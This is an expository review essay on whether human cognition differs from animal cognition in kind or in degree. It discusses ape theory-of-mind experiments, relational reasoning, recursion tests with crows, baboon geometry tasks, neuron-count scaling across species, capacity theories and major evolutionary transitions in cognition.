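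Medical News Today reported the finding as evidence that great apes can tell when others have false beliefs. This may be right, but the conclusion depends on where apes look in the few seconds before somebody acts, and that measure has been unreliable in humans. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to replicate four well-known studies of this type with people. Only one replicated reliably, and it no longer did once they removed a flaw in its design. Apes have also failed when they had to choose a container, as in a false-belief experiment that Call and Tomasello published in 1999. Until apes reliably pass a task that requires them to act, we can't tell whether they have the full ability or a more limited one that guides only their expectations.

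Newer work requires apes to act, though it tests whether they respond to ignorance, not false belief. Luke Townrow and Krupenye (2025) had three bonobos watch as someone hid a treat under one of three cups. A human partner, who would hand over the treat if he found it, either saw where it went or had his view blocked. When he had not seen, the bonobos pointed to the right cup about 1.5 seconds sooner and on about 20% more trials. They were adjusting their communication to what he didn't know, but they could do this by tracking only whether he had seen the treat being hidden, without representing a belief that contradicts their own.

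A study from 2026 comes closer to that requirement. Amalia Bastos and Krupenye tested Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up among people and learned to communicate with printed symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then pretended to empty one. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi usually pointed to the other cup, and he preferred real juice when he could have it. He apparently kept track of imaginary juice without mistaking it for real juice. Sloman's example of the man who believes in fairies requires a similar ability to hold information while blocking its normal uses. But Kanzi was one animal with a very unusual upbringing, and the experiment did not involve anyone else's beliefs.

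These experiments have considerably narrowed the gap in theory of mind between animals and humans since 2008. They also count against the claim by Penn and colleagues that animals have nothing even remotely like a theory of mind. Penn and colleagues themselves said that applying one's own experience of a barrier to someone else would be strong evidence of one, and the apes appear to have done this.

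### One deficit for every gap

Penn and colleagues find the same pattern in every kind of task, from judging sameness to using tools. They think it unlikely that humans evolved a separate improvement for each task, and suggest that all the improvements depend on one system for reasoning about relations between relations. They consider this system necessary but not sufficient for the other human abilities, since language, for example, has specialisations of its own.

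Other researchers had already proposed theory of mind or language as the single cause. Theory of mind can't easily explain why chimpanzees struggle with tube tasks. Language is a more serious candidate, but Penn and colleagues cite a man with brain damage who could no longer produce or understand sentences and had lost words such as "believe" and "want". He still managed his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and theory of mind. Some people with dementia, by contrast, have largely normal language but fail theory-of-mind tests and have trouble combining spatial relations. And decades of teaching symbols to apes, dolphins and parrots have not given any of them human grammar.

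The man with brain damage had spoken normally for most of his life, so his case doesn't show that someone could develop these abilities without language. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie replied that words for relations help children form concepts, which the children keep even if they later lose the words. Gentner and Christie therefore see a graded difference between apes and humans that grows large through learning and culture. Their account doesn't explain why apes gain so much less from symbols than children do. Penn and colleagues are right to ask why language changes the human mind so profoundly but no other.

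To show how evolution could have added such a system, they describe LISA, a computer model of analogy that Holyoak had developed with John Hummel. LISA is a neural network that binds each role to its filler by firing their units at the same time. It represents "John loves Mary" by firing the units for John and the lover together, then those for Mary and the beloved. The same units represent "Mary loves John" when Mary fires with the lover and John with the beloved. The network stores its long-term memories in a simpler format that fuses each role with its filler. They suggest that animals may have only something like this simpler format.

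Building this into a network was hard. Penn and colleagues infer from this difficulty that the human ability is unlikely to be a by-product of a larger brain, and that our ancestors must have undergone a more fundamental change. This inference makes the difference a step in their argument. It is also one of the argument's weakest parts, because the difficulty of building one model by hand is weak evidence about what evolution or training might produce, and researchers have since looked for similar binding mechanisms in language models that nobody designed to have them.

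Halford, Phillips and Wilson accepted that humans are better at reasoning about relations, but they attributed the difference to working memory, the small store that holds information during a task. In their view, humans can quickly assign items to slots in a mental framework, such as "above" and "below", and then reassign them. They suggested a test in which food is hidden in one of two boxes, one above the other, and both boxes are moved before the animal searches. To find the food, the animal would have to remember whether it was in the upper or lower box.

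Halford and colleagues also thought that some animals might already have shown this ability. In a learning-set experiment, a monkey gets hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, only one of which hides food. With enough practice, some primates need just one trial per pair. If the first object they try has no food, they switch to the other, although they have never seen it rewarded. Halford's group interpreted this as binding the objects to a "rewarded" slot and an "unrewarded" slot. A simple rule, "if you lose, switch", would give the same result. Still, their reply makes the dispute easier to test, because a mind could have more or fewer slots and bindings.

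Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers denied that there was a single deficit. Working out someone's belief means finding a hidden cause of their behaviour, while ordering people by height means knowing which relations are transitive. They argued that neither task is a matter of comparing relations with relations, so humans probably have several special learning mechanisms. They added that LISA takes sentences as input and finds analogies between them, and that this gives no reason to think it could discover beliefs or gravity. Penn and colleagues conceded that LISA covers only a small part of human thought.

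Thomas Suddendorf, in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), argued instead that the gap appears large because all our closest relatives have died out. Humans shared the planet with Neanderthals and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* until some tens of thousands of years ago, and the gap would have looked much smaller then. If today's apes also die out, it will look wider to our descendants without any change in minds. Suddendorf also criticised Penn and colleagues for paying too little attention to differences among other primates. Great apes recognise themselves in mirrors and can work out where an object has gone after someone moves it out of sight, and he traced both abilities to an ancestor they share with us.

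Penn and colleagues accepted the point about extinction, writing that there would be no functional discontinuity to speak of if every organism that ever lived were still alive. In accepting it, they gave up only a claim about behaviour, since a new architecture can also evolve gradually. The point does not settle whether a chimpanzee's brain would reason about roles if it were simply larger. Penn and colleagues also rejected Adler's two categories, saying that the human difference is more than superficial but less than radical.

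### Recursion and nested sequences

In 2002, six years before *Darwin's mistake*, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch made a more limited proposal. They divided the language faculty into a broad part, which includes hearing, speaking and concepts, and a narrow part specific to language. They suggested that the narrow part might consist only of recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same kind, and that the rest differed from animal abilities mainly in degree.

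Penn and colleagues agreed that the recursion found in human languages is unique to humans, but argued that it could not be the whole difference, because animals also struggle with tasks that have nothing to do with language. Hauser and colleagues had suggested that recursion first evolved for some purpose other than communication. If so, human minds diverged from those of other animals before language arose, and their proposal does not explain what changed.

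Human recursion is limited in practice. A sentence such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" puts one mental state inside another, and Premack and Woodruff noted that people can manage only about four nested states. Any test therefore has to distinguish a mind that understands nesting but runs out of memory from one that never understood it. In 2006 researchers taught European starlings to recognise song patterns built from nested pairs. As Penn and colleagues pointed out, the birds may have used a simpler method, and nobody showed that they could apply the pattern to new sounds.

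Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues designed a better test in 2020. They taught subjects to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, and then gave them pairs of brackets that had never appeared together. The subjects could touch these in a nested order, such as [ { } ], or a crossed one, such as [ { ] }. Children aged three to five, adults in the United States and adults from the Tsimane' people of Bolivia mostly produced nested orders without further help. The three macaques began to do so only after additional training.

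In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues gave the test to two carrion crows. The crows did about as well as the children and better than the macaques, and they still produced nested orders when given three pairs of brackets instead of two. This seems to refute the claim that only humans can handle nesting, though Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot argued in 2023 that ordinary association could explain the crows' success. For example, a crow might touch two opening brackets, then touch the closing bracket that the second one reminds it of, which leaves only one bracket to touch. It would then have produced a nested sequence without representing one pair as inside the other.

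With three pairs, this strategy requires the crow to return to the earlier of two unfinished pairs at the right moment, so the crow needs some record of which pairs are unfinished. A device with a small fixed memory could keep such a record, so the result doesn't show that crows have a recursive routine that works at any depth. Success at this length doesn't show that children have one either. The experiments do show that children find the nested pattern much more readily than macaques do. Recursion has therefore become a weaker candidate for a clean break between animals and humans, at least when the test is a short sequence of familiar items.

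### Mental programs and geometry

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed a broader version in *Symbols and mental programs* (2022). They argue that humans store sequences and shapes as short programs in internal languages, such as one for geometry and another for music. A square might be stored as "draw a side, turn a right angle", repeated four times. An irregular figure can't be shortened this way, so its program is longer and people should find it harder to remember.

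Penn and colleagues hold that only humans can compare roles, while Dehaene and colleagues hold that only humans can compress what they perceive by composing and repeating instructions. These views are closer than the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests, because a program built from such instructions also needs variables, and Dehaene and colleagues apply their idea to several areas of thought. The encyclopedia places the two in opposite camps, with Penn and colleagues explaining many human abilities by one general skill and Dehaene and colleagues explaining them by innate modules.

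The mental-program proposal also resembles the program-searching model that Cantlon and Piantadosi use on the other side of the dispute. They think apes lack the memory to find such programs, while Dehaene and colleagues think apes lack the language to write them in.

To test for this language, Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and others (2021) compared people with baboons. Each screen showed six quadrilaterals. Five had the same shape in different sizes and rotations, and the task was to find the one with a different shape. The shared shape was one of 11, ranging from a square to a figure with no equal sides, parallel sides or right angles. People made fewer errors when the shared shape was more regular. This held for French adults, kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling. The baboons learned the task with other pictures, but regularity had no clear effect on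 their performance with quadrilaterals.

The team also tried to predict the errors with two models. A neural network trained to recognise objects predicted the baboons' errors well, but to account for human performance the team had to add a model that recorded exact properties such as parallel sides. Baboons and humans therefore differed in their pattern of errors as well as their overall scores, which is the kind of evidence Macphail asked for. If the baboons had only been less motivated or less attentive, their errors should still have partly followed the human order.

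A 2025 experiment with crows complicates this finding. Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder trained two carrion crows to peck at the odd item among six, such as a flower among crescent moons. When the crows then saw quadrilaterals, they did better with regular shapes than with irregular ones, so this advantage isn't unique to humans. But the crows might have been responding to symmetry or right angles without composing anything, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. The same doubt applies to people, whose success with squares was taken as evidence of mental programs. More convincing evidence would come from longer patterns, where instructions that repeat or nest predict the errors but simple visual features do not.

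### What remains of the gap

If one missing system caused all the failures, an animal should tend to pass all the tests or fail all of them. The results don't fit this well. Some baboons learned relational matching, but the baboons in the geometry experiment showed no sign of the human pattern. Crows have passed tests of relational matching, nested sequences and geometry, but rooks, their relatives, mostly failed to transfer what they had learned about traps. Apes predict what a mistaken person will do in tests that track where the apes look, but have failed tests that required them to make a choice. Penn and colleagues can reply that all the successes have simpler explanations, which is plausible for several of them. But those explanations differ from task to task, which makes a single deficit less useful for explaining the pattern.

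No animal has clearly passed a test, across many new problems, in which appearance and role suggest different answers. Nor has any animal learned a grammar whose categories share no common sound or look. A human child does well on these tasks after a few examples, so the remaining gap is large, and results from two crows or three bonobos can't close it. On other tasks, animals reached a version of the human result after much more training. This could reflect a different architecture, slower learning or a smaller working memory. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare how quickly each species learns and how much it can hold in mind, as well as whether it finally succeeds.

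## Neuron counts and the case for a continuous spectrum, 2005 to 2024

If minds differ only in amount, the number of neurons is an obvious amount to compare, since learning and memory both depend on neurons. For a long time researchers couldn't make this comparison properly because nobody had counted the neurons in a whole human brain. Textbooks gave the figure as 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls that when she and her fellow neuroscientist Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues about this figure in 2007, most thought it was well established, but none could cite an original source.

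The usual way to count cells is to examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope and scale up. This works for a region with a uniform structure, but a whole brain is far from uniform. Herculano-Houzel and Lent (2005), in *Isotropic Fractionator*, solved the problem by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid. A detergent dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and each neuron has one nucleus. The researchers stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, shake the liquid until they are evenly mixed, and count those in a few tiny samples. A second stain attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons but not of other cells. If a sample of volume *v* contains *n* nuclei, the liquid has a total volume *V*, and a fraction *f* of the nuclei carry NeuN, the number of neurons is

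*N* = *f* × *n* × *V*/*v*.

A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, they are too rare to affect comparisons between species. A more important limitation is that the detergent destroys the connections between neurons. The method can therefore measure how big a brain is, but it reveals very little about the brain's architecture.

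### How brains grow in rodents and primates

Herculano-Houzel's group found that brain mass *M* and neuron count *N* follow a power law, *M* = *cN*ᵇ, where *c* is a constant and the exponent *b* determines how quickly a brain gets heavier as it gains neurons. For whole brains, *b* is 1.550 in rodents and 1.056 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 35 times heavier (10 to the power 1.550), while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times heavier.

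A smaller brain can have more neurons than a larger one because neurons differ in size. Herculano-Houzel, Mota and Lent (2006) found in *Cellular scaling rules for rodent brains* that larger rodent brains have larger neurons as well as more of them. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2007) reported in *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* that the average size stays about the same in larger primate brains. So a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52-gram brain.

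The two rules give very different predictions for a brain of human size:

| | Rodent rule, 1.5 kg brain | Primate rule, 1.5 kg brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Mass of the cortex | 1,154 g | 1,412 g | 1,233 g |

Herculano-Houzel's group derived the primate rule without human data, so its close match for the whole human brain is a successful prediction. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The match for the cortex is much worse, since humans have about a third fewer cortical neurons than the rule predicts. But this shortfall does not support the view that humans evolved unusually many cortical neurons for their brain size.

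The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it is the average of only four men's brains, with a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has satisfactorily explained the difference. Even the lowest of the nine counts, 62 billion, is about five times what the rodent rule predicts, so the contrast with rodents still holds. The claim that humans have almost exactly the number expected of a primate is less certain.

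Neuron counts also vary a lot among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of the cortex, and in each the highest count was at least twice the lowest. Nobody suggests that people with fewer neurons lack theory of mind or symbolic thought. Herculano-Houzel warns that a relationship found across species need not hold within one species, where differences in connections and experience may matter more. If there is a threshold effect from the number of neurons, the threshold must lie below the normal human range.

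Elephants are another problem for any simple ranking by neuron count. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 251 billion of these were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The cortex can't have had more than about 6 billion, so humans still come first if only cortical neurons count. Counting only those neurons is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but the explanation then depends on where neurons are and what they do, as well as how many there are.

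If apes follow the primate rule, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Herculano-Houzel expects ability to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and perhaps to pass thresholds, because neurons work in combination. The same threefold increase would then add more ability between gorillas and humans than between baboons and gorillas. This could explain why ability seems to have jumped in humans even though their brains are scaled-up primate brains, but neuron counts can't confirm it, because they don't measure ability.

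### Prefrontal cortex, wiring, crows and genes

Human evolution could also have changed the brain's design while adding neurons. Much of the argument concerns the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and self-control. *The prefrontal cortex* gives the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's estimates of its share of the cortical surface: up to 29% in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys. Yet *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* puts only 7.6% of human cortical neurons there, and cites a figure of 8% for areas with similar functions in mice. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) describes a study of primates by Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and others that also found no relative increase in prefrontal neurons.

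These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers draw the region's border in different places. The 7.6% figure covers only cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. That part contains 10% of the cortex's grey matter, so Brodmann probably measured a much larger region. A region can also expand without gaining a larger share of the neurons if its neurons are further apart and have more connections between them.

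Smaers and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex grew faster than visual and motor areas in great apes, and faster still in humans. This fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that humans continued a trend that began in an ancestor they share with other apes. If so, the human prefrontal cortex differs from that of other apes in degree rather than kind, although the proportions of the brain have changed. *Development of prefrontal cortex* cites some researchers who make the stronger claim that humans have prefrontal regions with no counterpart in other species. A new region would be better evidence of a new design, but researchers would still have to show that it performs a new operation.

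Connections matter more directly, because they determine control flow. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* says that researchers have attributed the growth of the human frontal regions to more connections, not necessarily more neurons. In *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, the anthropologist Ralph Holloway argues that reorganisation was at least as important as growth. The same article describes large spindle-shaped neurons that might help with rapid social decisions. Researchers then believed that only apes and humans had these neurons, but whales and elephants have them too, so the cells are poor evidence of a human design.

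An increase in size can force a brain to reorganise. If every neuron were connected to every other, three times as many neurons would need about nine times as many connections. A brain would soon run out of room, so a larger brain has to connect each neuron to a smaller share of the rest. A difference in wiring between humans and chimpanzees therefore indicates a new design only if it goes beyond what the difference in size requires. The evidence on wiring is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the differences come from a new design or from size alone.

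Crows and their relatives have small brains, but Cantlon and Piantadosi note that their neurons are packed about as densely as monkeys'. They use this to explain why the birds do as well as monkeys at tasks such as producing nested sequences. Birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's, so these tasks don't require one. Neurons alone may still not be enough, because crows and monkeys may have independently evolved similar operations in different tissue.

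Cantlon and Piantadosi also attribute the human advantage to a denser cortex, which is hard to reconcile with Herculano-Houzel's data. She found no systematic change in density as primate brains get larger. By her figures, the human cortex has about 13 million neurons per gram, whereas the primate rule predicts about 18 million. The theory is more plausible if it refers to the number of neurons rather than their density.

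Genetic evidence most clearly supports the idea that humans got more of the same. The number of cortical neurons depends on how many progenitor cells an embryo has and how long they produce neurons. This period is longer in humans than in other primates. If each round of division doubled the progenitors, fewer than two extra rounds would triple the number of neurons. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that monkeys, apes and humans gained neurons as their genomes gained copies of DUF1220, a protein segment.

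Humans also have a unique gene, ARHGAP11B, which arose as a partial copy of an older gene after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. In 2015 researchers in Germany put it into mouse embryos. Progenitor cells multiplied, and some of the normally smooth brains developed folds. The gene's known effect is to produce more cells of existing kinds, so a discrete change in the genome can produce a difference of degree in the brain.

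### One capacity for every task

Cantlon and Piantadosi built a psychological theory on this evidence. They argue that evolution increased human information capacity, the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its subsystems per unit of time. They contrast this with "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability, such as theory of mind or grammar. Those theories can't all be right, and they don't explain why humans are also better at tasks that don't involve that ability.

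The capacity theory makes three predictions. Other species should have some success with every ability that supposedly sets humans apart. Humans should do measurably better on simple tests of learning and memory. And small increases in capacity should sometimes lead to new kinds of behaviour.

Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an experiment with a three-stage puzzle box as an example of partial success. Some chimpanzees and capuchins learned the first two stages from others, but only children aged three to four solved all three. They also describe a child and a bonobo, both two years old, who had been learning to communicate with printed symbols since they were three months old. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell "Put some water in the coke"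 from "Put some coke in the water", but had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

Cantlon and Piantadosi think the second kind of sentence requires the listener to hold more items in memory at once. That's plausible, but such a sentence also requires the listener to treat two foods as a single phrase, which others could regard as a separate grammatical ability. In general, partial success is weak evidence for the capacity theory, because Penn and colleagues expect it too.

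The evidence that humans do better on simple tasks is stronger. In the oddity task, an animal sees three objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one. Cantlon and Piantadosi give these figures for reaching 90% accuracy:

| Subjects | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Children aged six | 96 |
| Children aged three to five | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |

Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800 trials. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that no ancestor could have evolved a special skill for choosing between wooden blocks, so the differences must reflect general learning ability. But an object is odd only in relation to the other two, so a general system for reasoning about relations, such as the one Penn and colleagues propose, would also help with this task.

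The figures are also unevenly spaced. Monkeys needed 1.6 times as many trials as chimpanzees, and chimpanzees needed about 11 times as many as the younger children. If apes follow the primate scaling rule, there is no comparable jump in neuron counts between chimpanzees and children. The children may have learned faster because they already had language and experience of working out what an adult wanted. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute part of the children's advantage to instruction, which speeds up their learning further.

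The memory comparisons are better evidence for a general difference, because remembering pictures doesn't require comparing roles. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours. Pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000, and baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. In a test of list memory, pigeons forgot about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as humans. Baboons reproducing a series of locations were consistently above chance for only three or four items, while humans were above chance for up to six.

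An analysis of 108 experiments on sequences found that humans approached perfect accuracy within 10 trials. Pigeons took 300 trials to reach 95%, and rats needed thousands to do better than chance with sequences of three items. People have an advantage in some of these tests because they can name pictures and rehearse the names. But humans do better in so many of the tests that a single special ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

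### How memory limits the rules a learner can find

The theory's most distinctive claim is that a modest increase in capacity can make a new class of rules available. Cantlon and Piantadosi support this claim with their model, which searches for programs that produce a given sequence. It finds a pattern only when one of those programs is shorter than the sequence itself.

Whether a rule is shorter than the sequence it describes depends on the sequence's length. If each letter, number and operation in a program counts as one unit, "repeat A three times" is three units long, the same as AAA. "Repeat A four times" is also three units long, but it replaces four letters. A program that repeats ABB is seven units long, made up of three letters, two uses of "pair", one of "repeat" and a number. That is longer than two repetitions of ABB, which take six letters, but shorter than three, which take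 nine. A learner who can take in only six letters at a time would therefore have no reason to prefer the rule.

Finding the program also lets a learner generalise from AAABBBCCC to AABBCC and AAAABBBBCCCC, which it couldn't do if it had only memorised the letters. So a learner with too little memory to find the pattern also can't extend it to new cases.

As with the four memory slots, this argument assumes that animals already have the model's operations, which include recursion and logic. Cantlon and Piantadosi list many abilities that young children share with other primates, such as associative learning, iteration and sorting objects into categories. But the list omits recursion and the ability to bind any item to a role, which are close to what their opponents believe animals lack.

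The model's threshold, just above four or five items, doesn't fit chimpanzees very well. In one experiment, chimpanzees saw numerals flash on a screen and then touched their locations in order. They performed within the human range with five numerals, and with six they scored 65%, while humans scored 80%. Chimpanzees seem to have enough memory for simple patterns, yet apes often fail at relational matching, which involves only four items.

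Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that the chimpanzees had practised for a year, and that remembering locations is easier than comparing items. In a card game about finding matching pairs, chimpanzees could track fewer than four cards, compared with 12 for humans. But if capacity varies so much between tasks, we need to measure it independently of success at the task we want to explain. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that measuring it directly is difficult.

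Their account of children has a similar problem. They cite a developmental timetable in which children can handle one relation at a time at age one, two at age two, three at age five and four at age 11. Elsewhere they suggest that children become able to represent rules across four items between ages three and five, when performance on false-belief tasks also improves. Whether theory of mind appears at the predicted capacity therefore depends on how one counts the relations in a task.

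### What culture might explain

Another explanation is that humans get their most distinctive abilities from other people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, supporters of this view often accept that humans and other animals differ only quantitatively at first. They argue that those differences make culture possible, and that culture then produces qualitative differences. For example, exact number concepts depend on cultural tools such as number words, which not every human group has. Since people without these tools still have human brains, a large brain can't be enough to produce the concepts.

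Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published the best-known experimental evidence in 2007. They gave a battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking hidden rewards or comparing quantities, while others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution. The children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks the children got about 74% right, roughly twice the score of either ape species. The team concluded that young children have special social skills, which later help them learn everything else from their culture.

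This result is hard to explain with a theory of general capacity, which would most naturally predict that children would do better on both kinds of task. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can do anything children can do until about the age of three, which would explain the equal scores on physical tasks but not the unequal scores on social ones. They also argue that learning from others requires more capacity because the learner can't control the pace. That might explain part of the difference in copying, though it is less convincing for following a gaze. But the battery was biased against the apes, because they had to learn from and communicate with humans, while the children were dealing with their own species.

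Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because apes that humans raise and teach still don't reach the level of a human child. Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that something about the learner must also differ. Their theory is compatible with the cultural one, since a small advantage in learning could have let humans build up knowledge that then required more memory and attention. But if culture also supplies operations, such as ways of counting, enlarging an ape's brain wouldn't provide them.

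### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right to see psychological differences between humans and other primates as a matter of degree. She adds that "those differences in degree lead to differences in the kind". An opponent could say that she concedes the argument here. Penn and colleagues claim that the human mind works differently from an ape's, and Cantlon and Piantadosi seem to accept this when they say that some species can learn abstract rules and others can't.

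But Cantlon and Piantadosi concede only a gap in behaviour. They still deny that humans evolved a separate system to produce it, so in Adler's terms they believe in a superficial difference in kind. If an ape had a much larger capacity but an otherwise unchanged brain, Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect it to begin reasoning about roles, whereas Penn and colleagues would expect it to keep track of more things without comparing their roles.

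The distinction becomes less clear if more capacity changes how a mind solves a problem. In reversal learning, apes pick up a general rule, such as "switch when the reward stops", while lemurs and their relatives learn each reversal almost from scratch. Yet lemurs learn quickly when each problem has new objects. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this as evidence that capacity can produce qualitative differences. But Macphail would have seen a possible difference in mechanism, because one group is slower at only some of the problems. To support the continuous view, researchers would have to show that lemurs have the operations needed for the general rule but not enough memory to use them.

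Human adults who have to remember other things at the same time tend to match objects by appearance instead of comparing relations. Relational reasoning therefore needs spare capacity, but it may also need a special system. A more informative test would reduce the burden on apes, for example by leaving every item in view and giving them unlimited time. If apes that can remember five numerals still failed at relational matching under these conditions, a lack of memory would be a poor explanation.

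## Major transitions in the evolution of nervous systems, 1995 to 2025

Penn and colleagues see one large step, between humans and all other animals, while Cantlon and Piantadosi see none. Other researchers believe that minds went through several steps, most of them long before apes evolved. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described four kinds of creature and placed them on the floors of an imaginary Tower of Generate-and-Test. On every floor, one process produces candidates and another removes the bad ones. The floors differ in what the candidates are and where they are tested.

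Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, keep the design they were born with. Their genes vary, and those with bad designs die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat those that bring a reward, as Morgan's dog did with the gate, but their first mistake may kill them. Popperian creatures reduce this risk by testing actions in an inner model of the world, so that, in the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, their hypotheses die in their stead. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made. Gregory's example was a pair of scissors, which lets its owner do things that would otherwise be slow or dangerous. Dennett counts words among the most important of these tools.

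He also gave a reason not to judge an animal's floor by what it produces. Beavers seem to plan their dams, but when a researcher called Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. The sound had apparently set off a simple routine.

In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) called the four kinds of creature in his tower caricatures and admitted that he had said too little about how one could evolve into the next. The tower looks like a series of discrete steps because trial and error alone doesn't give a creature an inner model. But Dennett suggested that in some animals a bad option feels bad before they try it, which screens out mistakes without a full model of the consequences. For example, a rat that falls ill after eating something may avoid the smell from then on. Dennett saw this as an extreme case on something like a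 continuum from easy lessons to hard ones. He wanted to treat evolution as gradual while marking plateaus along the way, which a defender of the continuous view could accept.

### Five stages of learning

*Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition* (Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2021) defines a cognitive system as one that can learn and divides the history of animal minds into five stages. *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) lists the stages in order. In the first, the earliest animals with neurons could learn to ignore a harmless stimulus (habituation) or respond more strongly to an important one (sensitisation). In the second, animals with a central nervous system could also learn simple associations, such as that a certain smell predicts food. The third stage is unlimited associative learning, the fourth is imagination, and the fifth is the use of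 symbols and learning from culture.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define unlimited associative learning by five features:

- *Compound stimuli*: the animal can learn about a combination, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a particular smell.
- *Novel stimuli*: it can learn about things that meant nothing to it before.
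- *Second-order conditioning*: it can use one learned association as the basis for another, and so build up long chains.
- *Trace conditioning*: it can connect two events even if the first ends before the second begins.
- *Flexible values*: it quickly changes its behaviour when something good turns bad, or the reverse.

"Unlimited" means there are far more possible associations than any animal could form in its lifetime. Birch and colleagues think this kind of learning occurs in most vertebrates, in some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. If so, the ability probably evolved three times. They also treat the ability as evidence of consciousness. *Learning and the biology of consciousness* (2021) argues that it "may have a more limited role" there, but the classification of minds doesn't depend on that question.

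Unlimited associative learning would look most like a step if its five features always occurred together. Birch and colleagues predict that the features usually do, because they share mechanisms. For instance, damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so it should also impair the other features. There is still little evidence for this prediction. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have shown second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compounds, but only in separate experiments, as far as Birch and colleagues know. Pond snails have shown second-order conditioning with tastes, although Ginsburg and Jablonka suspect that snails don't have all five features.

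Even if the features appear together, the cause might be a threshold effect. An animal needs working memory both to compare complex patterns and to connect events separated in time, and working memory can grow gradually.

The second stage has a different problem. Barron and colleagues cite reports that sea anemones, which have no brain, can learn associations. If these reports are right, associative learning could have evolved before central nervous systems did.

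### Transitions as changes of structure

Many of these theories borrow from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight transitions in the history of life, from the first cells to human language. In one, separate genes joined into chromosomes. Genes on the same chromosome are copied together, which reduces conflict between them, so natural selection could have favoured chromosomes immediately. Chromosomes only later allowed organisms to evolve gene networks that separate genes could not have formed.

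Barron and colleagues want to explain minds in the same way. They argue that any theory based on new abilities faces a dilemma. If an ability such as imagination helped the first animals that had it, ordinary natural selection explains why it evolved, and there is no need for a special category of major transitions. If it helped only their distant descendants, its origin remains unexplained, because natural selection can't favor an ability for its later benefits. Theorists are also likely to choose abilities that seem important to humans.

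They therefore define a transition as a change in the structure of the nervous system that alters its computational architecture, and with it the lineage's evolvability, meaning which new traits the lineage is likely to evolve. The new structure spreads at first because it does an old job using less energy, and the animal may gain no new ability at the time. Brains use a lot of energy (the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its daily energy), so selection should favour any structure that uses less.

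New kinds of learning can later increase evolvability further. When conditions change, learning may let a population survive with most of its genetic variety intact. Without learning, only the few members that happen to have the right genes may survive, leaving the population less able to adapt to the next change.

*The Major Transitions in the Evolution of Cognition*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's summary of the project it funded, describes the theory as a third way between two older explanations. One explains cognition by simple learning, within limits set by brain size and body type, and the other by a collection of specialised modules. Macphail and Lockard had disagreed along similar lines. The summary also describes much of the work as speculative.

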